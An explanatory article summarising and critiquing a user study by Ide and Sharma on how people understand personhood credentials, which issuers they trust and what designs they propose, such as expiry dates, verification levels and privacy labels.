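Most participants didn't recognise the term "personhood credential" and guessed that it meant some form of personal identification, often biometric. After watching a short video, everyone could identify the credential's main purpose, up from 85% before. Some confusion remained, and one woman worried that sharing only a personhood credential might reveal details of her criminal record to an employer.

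The interview questions may have encouraged such confusion. Four of the six scenarios involved banking, healthcare, government services and employment background checks, where people usually have to prove who they are. The answers therefore partly show how people want to prove their identity, rather than how they want to stay anonymous.

Participants did see benefits. One woman who earned money from online surveys thought bots were taking her places, and a gamer was tired of playing against them. Both wanted services to check that other users are people.

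Governments were the most trusted issuers in every scenario, followed by nonprofits. But some participants found private companies acceptable for social media and AI chatbots, and one said she didn't want a government credential for social media because it would add "another layer of surveillance". Her objection is more relevant to an anonymous forum than the general preference for governments, which came mostly from people imagining a bank or a hospital.

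The participants also sketched designs, which Ide and Sharma developed into recommendations:

- **Expiry dates.** One man wanted a credential that lasts between 30 days and a year and reminds him before it expires.
- **A choice of evidence.** People could use an ID for banking and something less revealing for social media. Ide and Sharma propose levels of verification that start with an email address or phone number.
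- **A video call at enrolment.** Staff would ask questions and have the applicant show the room, to check that nobody was controlling her.
- **Repeated checks.** The wallet would sometimes ask for a face or fingerprint, and could refuse to work in an unfamiliar place.
- **Clear labels.** Apps would summarise what data they collect, like the privacy labels in Apple's app store.

Expiry dates and clear labels fit personhood credentials well, but the lowest level of verification, an email address, does not, because one person can have many addresses. A video call might catch an operator sitting beside the applicant, but AI can now fake the applicant. Blocking credential use from unfamiliar places would make a stolen credential less useful, but it would also lock out travellers and refugees, and someone would have to check where holders are.

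Participants disagreed about whether to have one issuer or several. Some wanted a single issuer because it would be simpler, and one of them suggested the government. Another participant wanted several companies to hold synchronised copies of people's information, so that each could notice if another misused it. That would spread power among the companies, but a thief could get all the information by breaking into any one of them.
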